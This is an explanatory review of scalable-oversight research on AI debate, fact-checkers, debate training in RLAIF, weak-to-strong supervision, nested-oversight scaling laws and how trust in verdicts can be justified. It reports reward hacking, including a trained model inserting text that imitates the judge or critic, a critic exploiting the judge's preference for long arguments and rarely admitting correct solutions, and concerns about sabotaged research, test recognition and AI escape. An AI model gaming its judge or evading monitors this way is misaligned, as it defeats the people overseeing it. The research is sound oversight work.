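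*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study by researchers at the University of Buenos Aires and other institutions, used judges who could already hold a wrong belief about the subject. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to believe the false statement.

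Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements. The researchers recruited 507 people, about half of whom had the wrong general belief. Each person took part in only one debate or consultancy. In one of the five conditions, people judged a debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

| Condition | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
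| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Of these changes, only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The judges gave 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so this condition alone does not show that the judges did better than a coin toss. They also started about ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean.

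Other results from the study make it more likely that the effect is real. The people who later discussed the debate had also improved after reading it. Accuracy after the debate was 61.3% across both groups, and 74% among people who were at least 75% confident. That is far below the 94% that Khan and colleagues' judges reached at the same level of confidence when they could rely on verified quotations.

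The researchers also gave the debates to language models without telling them what to believe.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were significant. Most of the models were much more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title could give the impression that people were the better judges. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, which left little room for the debate to improve their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right 72% of the time before the debate, but did no better than chance after reading capable arguments for both sides.

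The researchers told models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief, so that the judges would have more to learn. Debate then raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50% to 60%. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy with the mistaken belief fell from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its mistaken belief may just have been following the first instruction.

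Combining judges helped people more than models. When people's answers were combined in a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up the correct answer 26% of the time when they had it and adopted it 18% of the time when they didn't. In panels of different models, these rates were 19% and 26%. The researchers consider the panel results preliminary.

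*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports better results from debate than from consultancy for claims about Covid-19, on which people often have strong views.

### Fact-checks that made verdicts worse

In an experiment with three invented worlds, judges were easier to mislead when they could check some of the debaters' claims. The debaters were two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a page-long description of the world under discussion. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, did not see the description. In some debates, it could ask a fact-checker a limited number of questions about the debaters' statements. The fact-checker, also a copy of the 70B model, had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

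The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 fact-checks, which comes from 39.

| Fact-checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, two fact-checks increased the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 30. The smaller judge's increase with one fact-check could be due to chance, but its increase with two probably is not. A perfect score in 39 debates is encouraging but compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

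One of the two main causes of debates going wrong only after fact-checking was that the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater when the judge asked about it. This happened in about 60% of the larger judge's cases. For example, the judge asked whether the description stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The government had paid, and the description did not mention whether there was a dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". The judge then trusted the honest debater less.

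In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as evidence for the debater's whole argument. A more accurate fact-checker would not have prevented this mistake.

The theorems about debate assume that the opponent directs the judge to the step that matters and that the judge evaluates it correctly. In this experiment, the judge chose what to check, often chose badly, and sometimes got a wrong answer. The verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment avoid some of these problems because the debaters choose the passages and a program only compares the words.

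The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no fact-checks and no knowledge of the world, so the dishonest debaters were probably easy to recognise. In the debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater accepted the most damaging fact, that the country's new iron industry had outgrown its old bronze industry, and disputed only how much this mattered. A more skilful liar might have denied the fact, which would have made fact-checks more useful.

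### Consultants who settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the debate contest with a joint search for the answer. Two models first answered a difficult multiple-choice question independently, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which one was right and the other wrong. Each model then read the other's argument, identified the specific point on which they disagreed, and decided whether to switch to the other's answer. They had up to five turns to agree, after which a weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

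In the debates used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its original answer throughout. The table shows accuracy averaged over two pairs of consultants, three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant in each pair, without a judge | 64.6% |

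The judge's low score alone makes every other method look more impressive than it is. A judge choosing between two answers, one of them right, would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. On average, then, these judges learned nothing from the debates about which consultant to believe. Accuracy ranged from 69% on one set of science questions to 33% on the hardest questions, where the judge usually sided with the wrong consultant.

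Disagreement resolution did better, but its accuracy came almost entirely from the consultants. They agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, including when it was wrong. On average, the verdicts were slightly less accurate than the better consultant's original answers. The method may still be useful, because nobody would know in advance which consultant was better.

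Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest consultant would be a problem for both their method and debate. This limits the method's usefulness for oversight, because one reason to have a judge is that the models may be unreliable. Stronger judges also did about three to four points better after debate than after disagreement resolution, which suggests that they could learn from the conflict.

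The paper also includes a proof that collaboration beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants know fairly well when they are right. The proof assumes that a judge with no ability to solve the problem can only guess between two disputed answers. It therefore doesn't cover the situation debate was designed for, in which a judge who could never solve the problem can still check one small step. Whether real judges can do this depends on the debaters finding a step that is easy enough, as the critic did with the tree of three points.

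### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge lacks | Comparison | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | The story | Consultancy with assigned answers | 10 points better for people, 22 for models |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker models | Skill, when the judge sees everything | Judge alone | No consistent gain |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | Skill | Open consultancy | 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, none in two |
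| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People | Knowledge of the subject | Their own earlier answers | 16 points better |
| The same study | Models | Often very little | Their own earlier answers | Mixed |
| Invented worlds | Models | The description | Debate with fact-checks | Better without a few fact-checks |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker models | Skill | Two separate consultants | 8 points worse |

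Differences in what the judge lacks explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Debaters can easily pass on a missing fact, especially with a verified quotation, but a missing skill is harder to make up for because the judge may need that same skill to follow the argument. Debate can still help if the critic turns the problem into a check the judge can do, though the debaters apparently failed to do this on the hardest questions in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

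A judge's prior knowledge also limits how much debate can improve accuracy. People who started near 50% could improve a lot, while models that started above 90% could hardly improve and had more to lose. This explains why the same debates could help people but do little for most models, even without any general difference between human and artificial judges.

The experiments also differ in whether debaters choose their positions. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, so its opinion was useful evidence about the answer. When researchers assign one debater to each side, a debater's support for an answer is no evidence that it is correct, so the judge has to rely on the quality of the arguments. Assigned positions are therefore a harder test, and they are closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI, in which a capable system argues for something false.

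The gap between judge and debaters probably matters too, though the evidence is less clear. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate. Gemma-3-4B fits this pattern, since it was much weaker than the debaters and lost accuracy. People fit it less well, since they presumably knew far less about the subjects than Claude Opus 4.5 and still improved. They may have been better than a small model at weighing arguments about unfamiliar subjects. Some experiments changed the judge but kept the same debaters. In the invented worlds, the smaller judge reached far more wrong verdicts than the larger one, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, debate did better relative to disagreement resolution when the judge was stronger. But a stronger judge is also better at judging in general, so these results do not show how much the gap itself matters.

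### How accurate a judge would need to be

Judges can beat a baseline and still be wrong too often for people to rely on their verdicts. Human judges in these experiments did best in debates about hidden stories, where they were right 88% of the time. That is 28 percentage points better than guessing without the story, but about one verdict in eight was still wrong. If a larger conclusion needs ten such verdicts to be right, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right only 28% of the time. To raise this to 95%, each verdict would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

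Barnes and Christiano's physics debates required similar precision because the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. The recent experiments are too small to establish that accuracy, even if their judges had reached it. A judge who decides 300 debates without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

A larger experiment would give a more precise figure, but only for similar questions and debaters. The model debaters in the experiments above were told to argue for an answer or gave their own opinion of one. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments, but they did not reward debaters in training for persuading a particular judge. A judge who is right 88% of the time against such debaters may do much worse against one that has learned which mistakes that judge makes.

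## What happens when verdicts are used to train stronger systems

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do much worse during training, when the model can learn which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose a judge is 97.5% accurate, and its only mistake is to believe any answer that contains the phrase "by a well-known theorem". If the model learns to use the phrase every time, the judge will accept every answer. If half of those answers are wrong, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

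This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. It is common in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where one AI model judges another's outputs and training makes the highly rated outputs more likely. Debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing the trick, but the opponent can also learn tricks.

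### Training debaters on mathematics problems

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading comprehension questions, so the result does not show whether a model trained this way gives better answers when it chooses its own.

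Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

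The researchers compared three ways of setting the reward:

- In ordinary RLAIF, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- In debate, the same model also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
- In training on verified answers, a program rewards Alice if her final answer matches the known one. With the other two methods, the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

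| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed level |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Stayed level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on verified answers. Its accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers do not know why.

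The Matthews correlation coefficient of the judge's decisions is 1 if they are always right and about 0 if they are no better than guesses. When the judge worked alone, the coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The decline after the peak matters more, because a developer without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and would probably keep training while it fell.

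When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, she learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. At 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of cases, and by 60% she did it in almost all of them. During this training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, she did not learn to do this, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

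### Critics who exploit the judge

Bob's critiques had to be short for debate to work. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice gets the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she can't learn from it.

Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them in some way.

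By the end of training, Bob rarely admitted that a solution was correct, even with the limit and instructions to confirm correct ones. In a post about the experiment, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they mostly do not mind if Bob lies. They compare him to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible regardless of guilt. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer from the debate.

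This is reasonable as long as right answers still get more reward than wrong ones despite Bob's false objections. Kenton and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which a critic increasingly misled the judge, yet the other model's answers still became more accurate. The judge's accuracy and the trained model's accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions, so a developer would need to track both.

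It can be hard to convince a weak judge of the truth. In a separate test, Bob learned reasonably well to classify solutions as right or wrong when the researchers used known answers to reward him, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct classification. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Training with the judge alone then went wrong faster. Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more, bringing her accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. But the arguments were poor, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice replying with accusations and text in capital letters.

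In another run without Bob, Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that splitting work into smaller pieces is enough to protect a weak judge, though only one format was tested.

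In one run, the researchers told Alice, the model being trained, to give wrong answers, but training soon led it to ignore the instruction. They call this a mild test because a model that had acquired a hidden goal in earlier training might behave differently.

Mathematics also differs from the tasks debate is meant for. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so even if Bob found a flaw in Alice's reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether her answer was wrong. That is much harder than checking one step. On questions with no agreed answer, a judge may find it even harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. The judge and the debaters were similar models, so a person overseeing a much more capable system might fail in other ways.

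### Using debate to train the supervisor

Debate can also improve a weak model before it supervises a strong one. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a strong model, Qwen-14B, argue for opposite answers to each question. They trained a weaker model, Qwen-7B, to use the transcripts to pick the correct answer. Four versions of the weaker model, each trained on different debates about the same questions, then labelled new questions. The strong model learned from the average of their labels.

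| Test | Weak model alone | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels made with debate | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

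With debate, the strong model recovered 57% to 77% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels, compared with 30% to 51% with ordinary weak labels. These percentages exaggerate the effect, because the gaps were only two to four percentage points wide and debate added about one point or less. On human preferences, even the model trained on correct labels did little better than chance, so the 70% recovered there means very little.

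The weak model also learned to use the debates by training on questions with correct labels, which may not exist for harder questions. The experiment shows that a weak model can extract useful information from a stronger model's arguments, but not that it could still do so after the stronger model had been trained against it.

### Errors passed from one round to the next

A wrong verdict can cause more than one wrong answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who start out not knowing how the judge will decide and must learn this from the judge's decisions on a series of questions, without ever seeing the correct answers.

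For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that the best learner can master with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge decides k debates wrongly, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With ordinary labelled examples, k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes. So a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could produce a model that is wrong far more often. This is a worst case, in which the wrong decisions come when they do the most damage.

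In amplification, mistakes can also pass from one model to the next, because each model learns from answers that its predecessor helped to produce. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process for up to 12 rounds, using very small models and no human overseers. In one task, a model learned to find a route through a single room. A fixed program then joined its routes into longer ones through several rooms, and the model learned to produce these directly. Each round added a room, up to 13.

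| Starting accuracy with one room | Average accuracy with 2 to 13 rooms after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 79.9% | 19.4% |
| 99.4% | 80.9% |

Some of this decline is expected when an answer depends on a chain of steps. If errors in different rooms were independent, joining the starting models' one-room answers would give the right route about 25% of the time for the weaker model and 96% for the stronger one, averaged over the same grids. Both models ended up below these figures, so the repeated training seems to have reduced accuracy further. It still worked much better than training the model on its own direct attempts at larger grids, which brought little or no improvement.

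The rule for combining answers can also be wrong. In another task, the program split long sums into shorter ones and joined the results. For 1160 + 2245, the model might correctly add 11 and 22 to get 33, and 60 and 45 to get 105. Joining these gives 33105, but the right answer is 3405. Accuracy improved for a few rounds and then fell. When the researchers removed sums that needed a digit carried from one part to the other, the model kept improving and even learned to solve sums that needed a carry. The researchers knew exactly when their rule would fail, but an overseer who splits up a question about transit policy usually won't know this.

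### Overseeing a stronger system in small steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players. If the overseer has a rating of G in a particular game and the other system has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

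1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, both as the overseer and as the system being overseen. In Debate, the overseer was the judge. In Mafia, a group had to identify an impostor. In Backdoor Code, the overseer had to notice a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it had to stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play. The researchers then compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes.

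The Debate results were encouraging. On three of four question sets, models with greater general ability were better judges but barely better at arguing for a wrong answer. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did.

These ratings can be used to analyze nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, and every one has to succeed. In one of the paper's illustrative settings, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability. Each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in the game, and an overseer has a 200-point lead against a system of equal general ability. With n equal steps, the overseer's lead at each step is 200 − 500/n.

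| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | −50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points | 61% | 14% |

A chain of two steps works best, but it still fails more than 80% of the time. For it to succeed 95% of the time, the overseer would have to win each step about 97.5% of the time, which requires a lead of roughly 630 points.

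Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole chain's chance of success only if the steps are independent. The product is too low if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and too high if an unnoticed error in one step makes the next overseer less reliable.

For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues calculate the following chances of success with the best number of steps:

| Game | Success of the whole chain |
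|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate appears to be far ahead of the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time in Debate, whereas random play almost never wins the others. The figures also come from lines fitted to the ratings, not from actual chains of models. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. In a post about an earlier version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they wrote that success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 points, but in the later paper, success in Debate levels off at about 50%.

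None of these games involved training a model. Engels and colleagues count a step as successful if the overseer wins, but in real nested oversight the step would also have to produce a model that people could trust as the next overseer.

### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have run many rounds of amplification with people, in which each new model learns from answers that people wrote with the previous model's help. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, a program split and combined the questions for the models, so the experiment could not show how human mistakes build up. No one seems to have trained a model through debate, used it to judge the training of a stronger model, and repeated this for several generations. The DeepMind experiment trained one generation with one fixed judge.

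People may never make the individual judgments used in this training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens (pieces of words) long, far too many for a person to read quickly. They expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

For questions without known answers, one proposal is to train small models and check the results with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss any that also fool the stronger one. That risk is serious because capable models make some of the same mistakes.

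## What can justify trust in the verdicts besides the overseers' judgments

If a developer uses a stronger model to check a weaker judge, she then needs a reason to trust the stronger model. A sceptic can turn this problem into a general argument against amplification and debate:

1. A verdict depends only on leaf judgments and on the rules for splitting questions and combining answers.
2. These rules add no evidence about the world.
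3. Overseers cannot show that their judgments are reliable by making more judgments of the same kind.
4. So any warrant for a verdict, meaning good reason to believe that it is true, has to come from somewhere else.

### A gauge checked only against itself

The third premise resembles a puzzle in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She then counts it as a success that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full. She does the same every day. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record by her count, and she concludes that it is reliable.

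Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne's record is worthless because the gauge would have earned the same perfect score if its needle moved at random.

Checking the gauge against a dipstick would give her evidence about whether it works. Suppose she starts out thinking the gauge has a 50% chance of working. A working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one 25% of the time. After three agreements in a row, the probability that the gauge works is about 98%. If she compares the gauge with itself, the readings agree whether or not it works, so the probability stays at 50%.

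If an overseer approves 1,000 leaf judgments, rereads them, approves them again and reports that she found no errors, she is in Roxanne's position. A review by another copy of the same model is only a little better, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem affects any theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable. On such a theory, someone who sees a red-looking table can conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is not a white table under a red lamp, without checking the lighting. But if people had to establish that a source was reliable before learning from it, they would need a second source to do so, then a third to establish that the second was reliable, and so on. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued on similar grounds that nobody had established a standard of truth.

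*Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses the puzzle as a problem for process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. Roxanne would then be justified in believing the gauge as long as it works, even if she has never checked it. A verdict from a debate could be justified in the same way. That is little help to a developer deciding whether to rely on the verdict, because an unreliable scheme might look the same to her.

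### Where the sceptic's argument fails

The first premise is misleading because debaters can bring in evidence that the judge lacked. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, for example, judges who had not read a story could rely on verified quotations from it. The judges still had to decide what the quotations meant, but their verdicts also rested on the quotations themselves, just as a jury's verdict rests on the evidence presented in court.

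The second premise is true, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Valid inference adds no evidence about the world, yet it can extend what someone knows. A person who can add and multiply single digits can work out the product of two ten-digit numbers she has never seen. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. If a model produced the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody has been able to factorise, any laptop could multiply them and confirm the answer almost instantly.

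So a weak overseer can have good reason to accept an answer she could never have found. But the scheme passes her errors upwards as well as her knowledge, so she needs evidence about how often she makes them.

The third premise mostly holds, except that an overseer's own judgments can count against her. If she gives contradictory answers to two wordings of the same question, we can tell without outside evidence that she has made a mistake. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence in her favour, because she could be making the same mistake both times.

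Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a related result about automated monitors. Suppose two runs of an AI system leave identical records, but the system has departed from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

Their example is a list of references. A made-up reference can have plausible authors, a title, a journal and a year, so a reader cannot tell from the paper alone that it is fake. A search of the literature can show whether the cited work exists. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

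This proof rules out a monitor that is right in every case, but not one that is usually right. Debate can also add to the record, because an opponent who looks for the reference and fails to find it can tell the judge. Unless the judge can repeat the search, though, she is just choosing which debater to believe.

### Tests, proofs and predictions

The most direct evidence besides the overseers' judgments comes from testing the verdicts on questions whose correct answers are known, but confirming higher accuracy takes more questions. About 300 correct answers in a row suggest an error rate below 1%. For trees with 1,000 leaves, an overseer might need an error rate of one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row to confirm.

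A test like this covers the whole scheme, including mistakes in training, but only for questions like the ones in the test. Questions with known answers are often easier than the ones a developer needs help with. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

Formal proof avoids both problems for the claims it covers. A computer program can check that every step follows from the axioms, so people don't have to follow the argument. But they still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a program that deletes every item in a list satisfies the requirement that its output be in alphabetical order. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes a transit plan good, so proof can cover at most parts of that question.

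Experiments can test verdicts about the world. If a scheme concludes that a new alloy will survive 10,000 bends, a laboratory can bend a sample that many times. Passing a test supports the verdict only to the extent that a pass would be less likely if the verdict were false, so a test that almost any metal would pass provides very little evidence. If the alloy would pass a test 90% of the time when the verdict is true and 30% of the time when it is false, passing triples the odds that the verdict is true.

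Some predictions, such as those about the transit system, take years to check, and some experiments are too dangerous to run. For example, it is hard to safely test what an AI would do if it had a real chance to escape human control. Researchers also have to trust the reported results, which is a problem if the AI being tested ran the experiment.

Outside checks do not have to cover every step of a task. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, a 100-step task might have only a 0.6% chance of containing no mistakes. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that if someone checks the work every 13 steps, and each check repairs 99% of faulty work and leaves correct work alone, the work is correct after every check at least 96% of the time. One equally good check at the end would do slightly better, but it would come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake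 such as deleting a database. Either way, someone needs evidence that the check repairs 99% of faulty work.

### Agreement between independent sources

Agreement can be strong evidence even when no single source is very reliable. Suppose two strangers each guess which of 1,000 towns a letter was posted in. Each is right only 10% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other towns. They will rarely agree on a wrong town, so if they name the same town, it is the right one about 92% of the time.

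This depends on their mistakes being independent. If both read the same misleading postmark, they might name the same wrong town 60% of the time when both are wrong. The town they agree on would then be right only about 2% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, language models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Overseers who say they worked separately may still have shared evidence or training, so their claim is not enough to show that their mistakes are independent. A developer can measure how often they make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, though the rate may differ on harder questions. She can also examine how each overseer reached its judgment. For example, a dipstick and a fuel gauge measure the same fuel by different physical means, so a fault in the gauge's wiring does not affect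 the dipstick. Finding two language models that differ this much is harder, because the models may have learned from many of the same texts.

### Training on weak labels

A strong model can sometimes learn to be more accurate than the overseer who labelled its training data. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training method let GPT-4 disagree with labels when it was confident, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This suggested that weak labels can bring out abilities a strong model already has.

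Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose an overseer labels contract clauses as fair or unfair and gets 10% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, and a model that already understands fairness may learn to ignore them. But if all the mistakes involve the same legal phrase, a model that learns what the overseer would say matches 100% of the labels, while one that learns which clauses are fair matches only 90%. Training favours the first model, and a stronger model is better at learning the overseer's mistakes.

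More recent results also show both possibilities. The strong model in Lang and colleagues' experiment outperformed its weak supervisor. The model that Google DeepMind trained with only a judge also overtook the judge, but then became less accurate. Generalisation from weak labels may produce a reliable model, but we need other evidence to show that it has.

### Measuring the error rate without an answer key

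The protocol that lets a debater overrule people on a small fraction of questions assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. A reader of the proposal asked how an experiment could verify this assumption when many of the questions have no known answers.

One option is to have experts recheck a random sample of an overseer's answers, taking a day over each question that she answered in a few minutes. If they disagree with her on 6 of 200 questions, the estimate of ε is 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. But this estimate counts only the mistakes that the experts don't share. If she is wrong on 5% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on two fifths of those, the estimate will still be 3%.

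An overseer's contradictions give a lower limit on her error rate. Suppose she answers many yes-or-no questions twice, in two wordings that mean the same thing, and contradicts herself on 10% of them. Exactly one of the two answers to each of those questions is wrong, so at least 5% of all her answers are wrong. The test gives no upper limit, because she may also have answered some questions wrongly both times.

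Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they both missed, using a method from biology for counting animals. Suppose they separately examine 1,000 judgments. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found. If she also found half of all the errors, there are about 30 in total, and ε is about 3%. Together they found 25, so they probably missed about five. If some errors are hard for both reviewers to see, the true number is higher.

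These methods can show that an overseer is worse than a protocol assumes. They are much less able to show that she is good enough, because each can miss errors that everyone makes. Researchers can find some of those errors by recording overseers' answers to questions before events settle them. Researchers should also draw their sample from the questions that trained debaters actually put to people.

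Another suggestion is to raise ε until the protocol can no longer make progress on the work its designers need, then lower it a little. This gives as much protection as the work allows, but it does not show that people's real error rate is below the chosen ε.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and others, sketches such an argument and identifies where the evidence is missing. The hypothetical system does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works on a question for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

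| Claim | Evidence the claim needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | A proof that models can afford those strategies, and a guarantee that training explored enough | Nobody knows how to provide the guarantee |
| With those strategies, the system is usually right | A proof that debate approximates the full computation, and tests of human judgment | The tests may not apply to questions without known answers |
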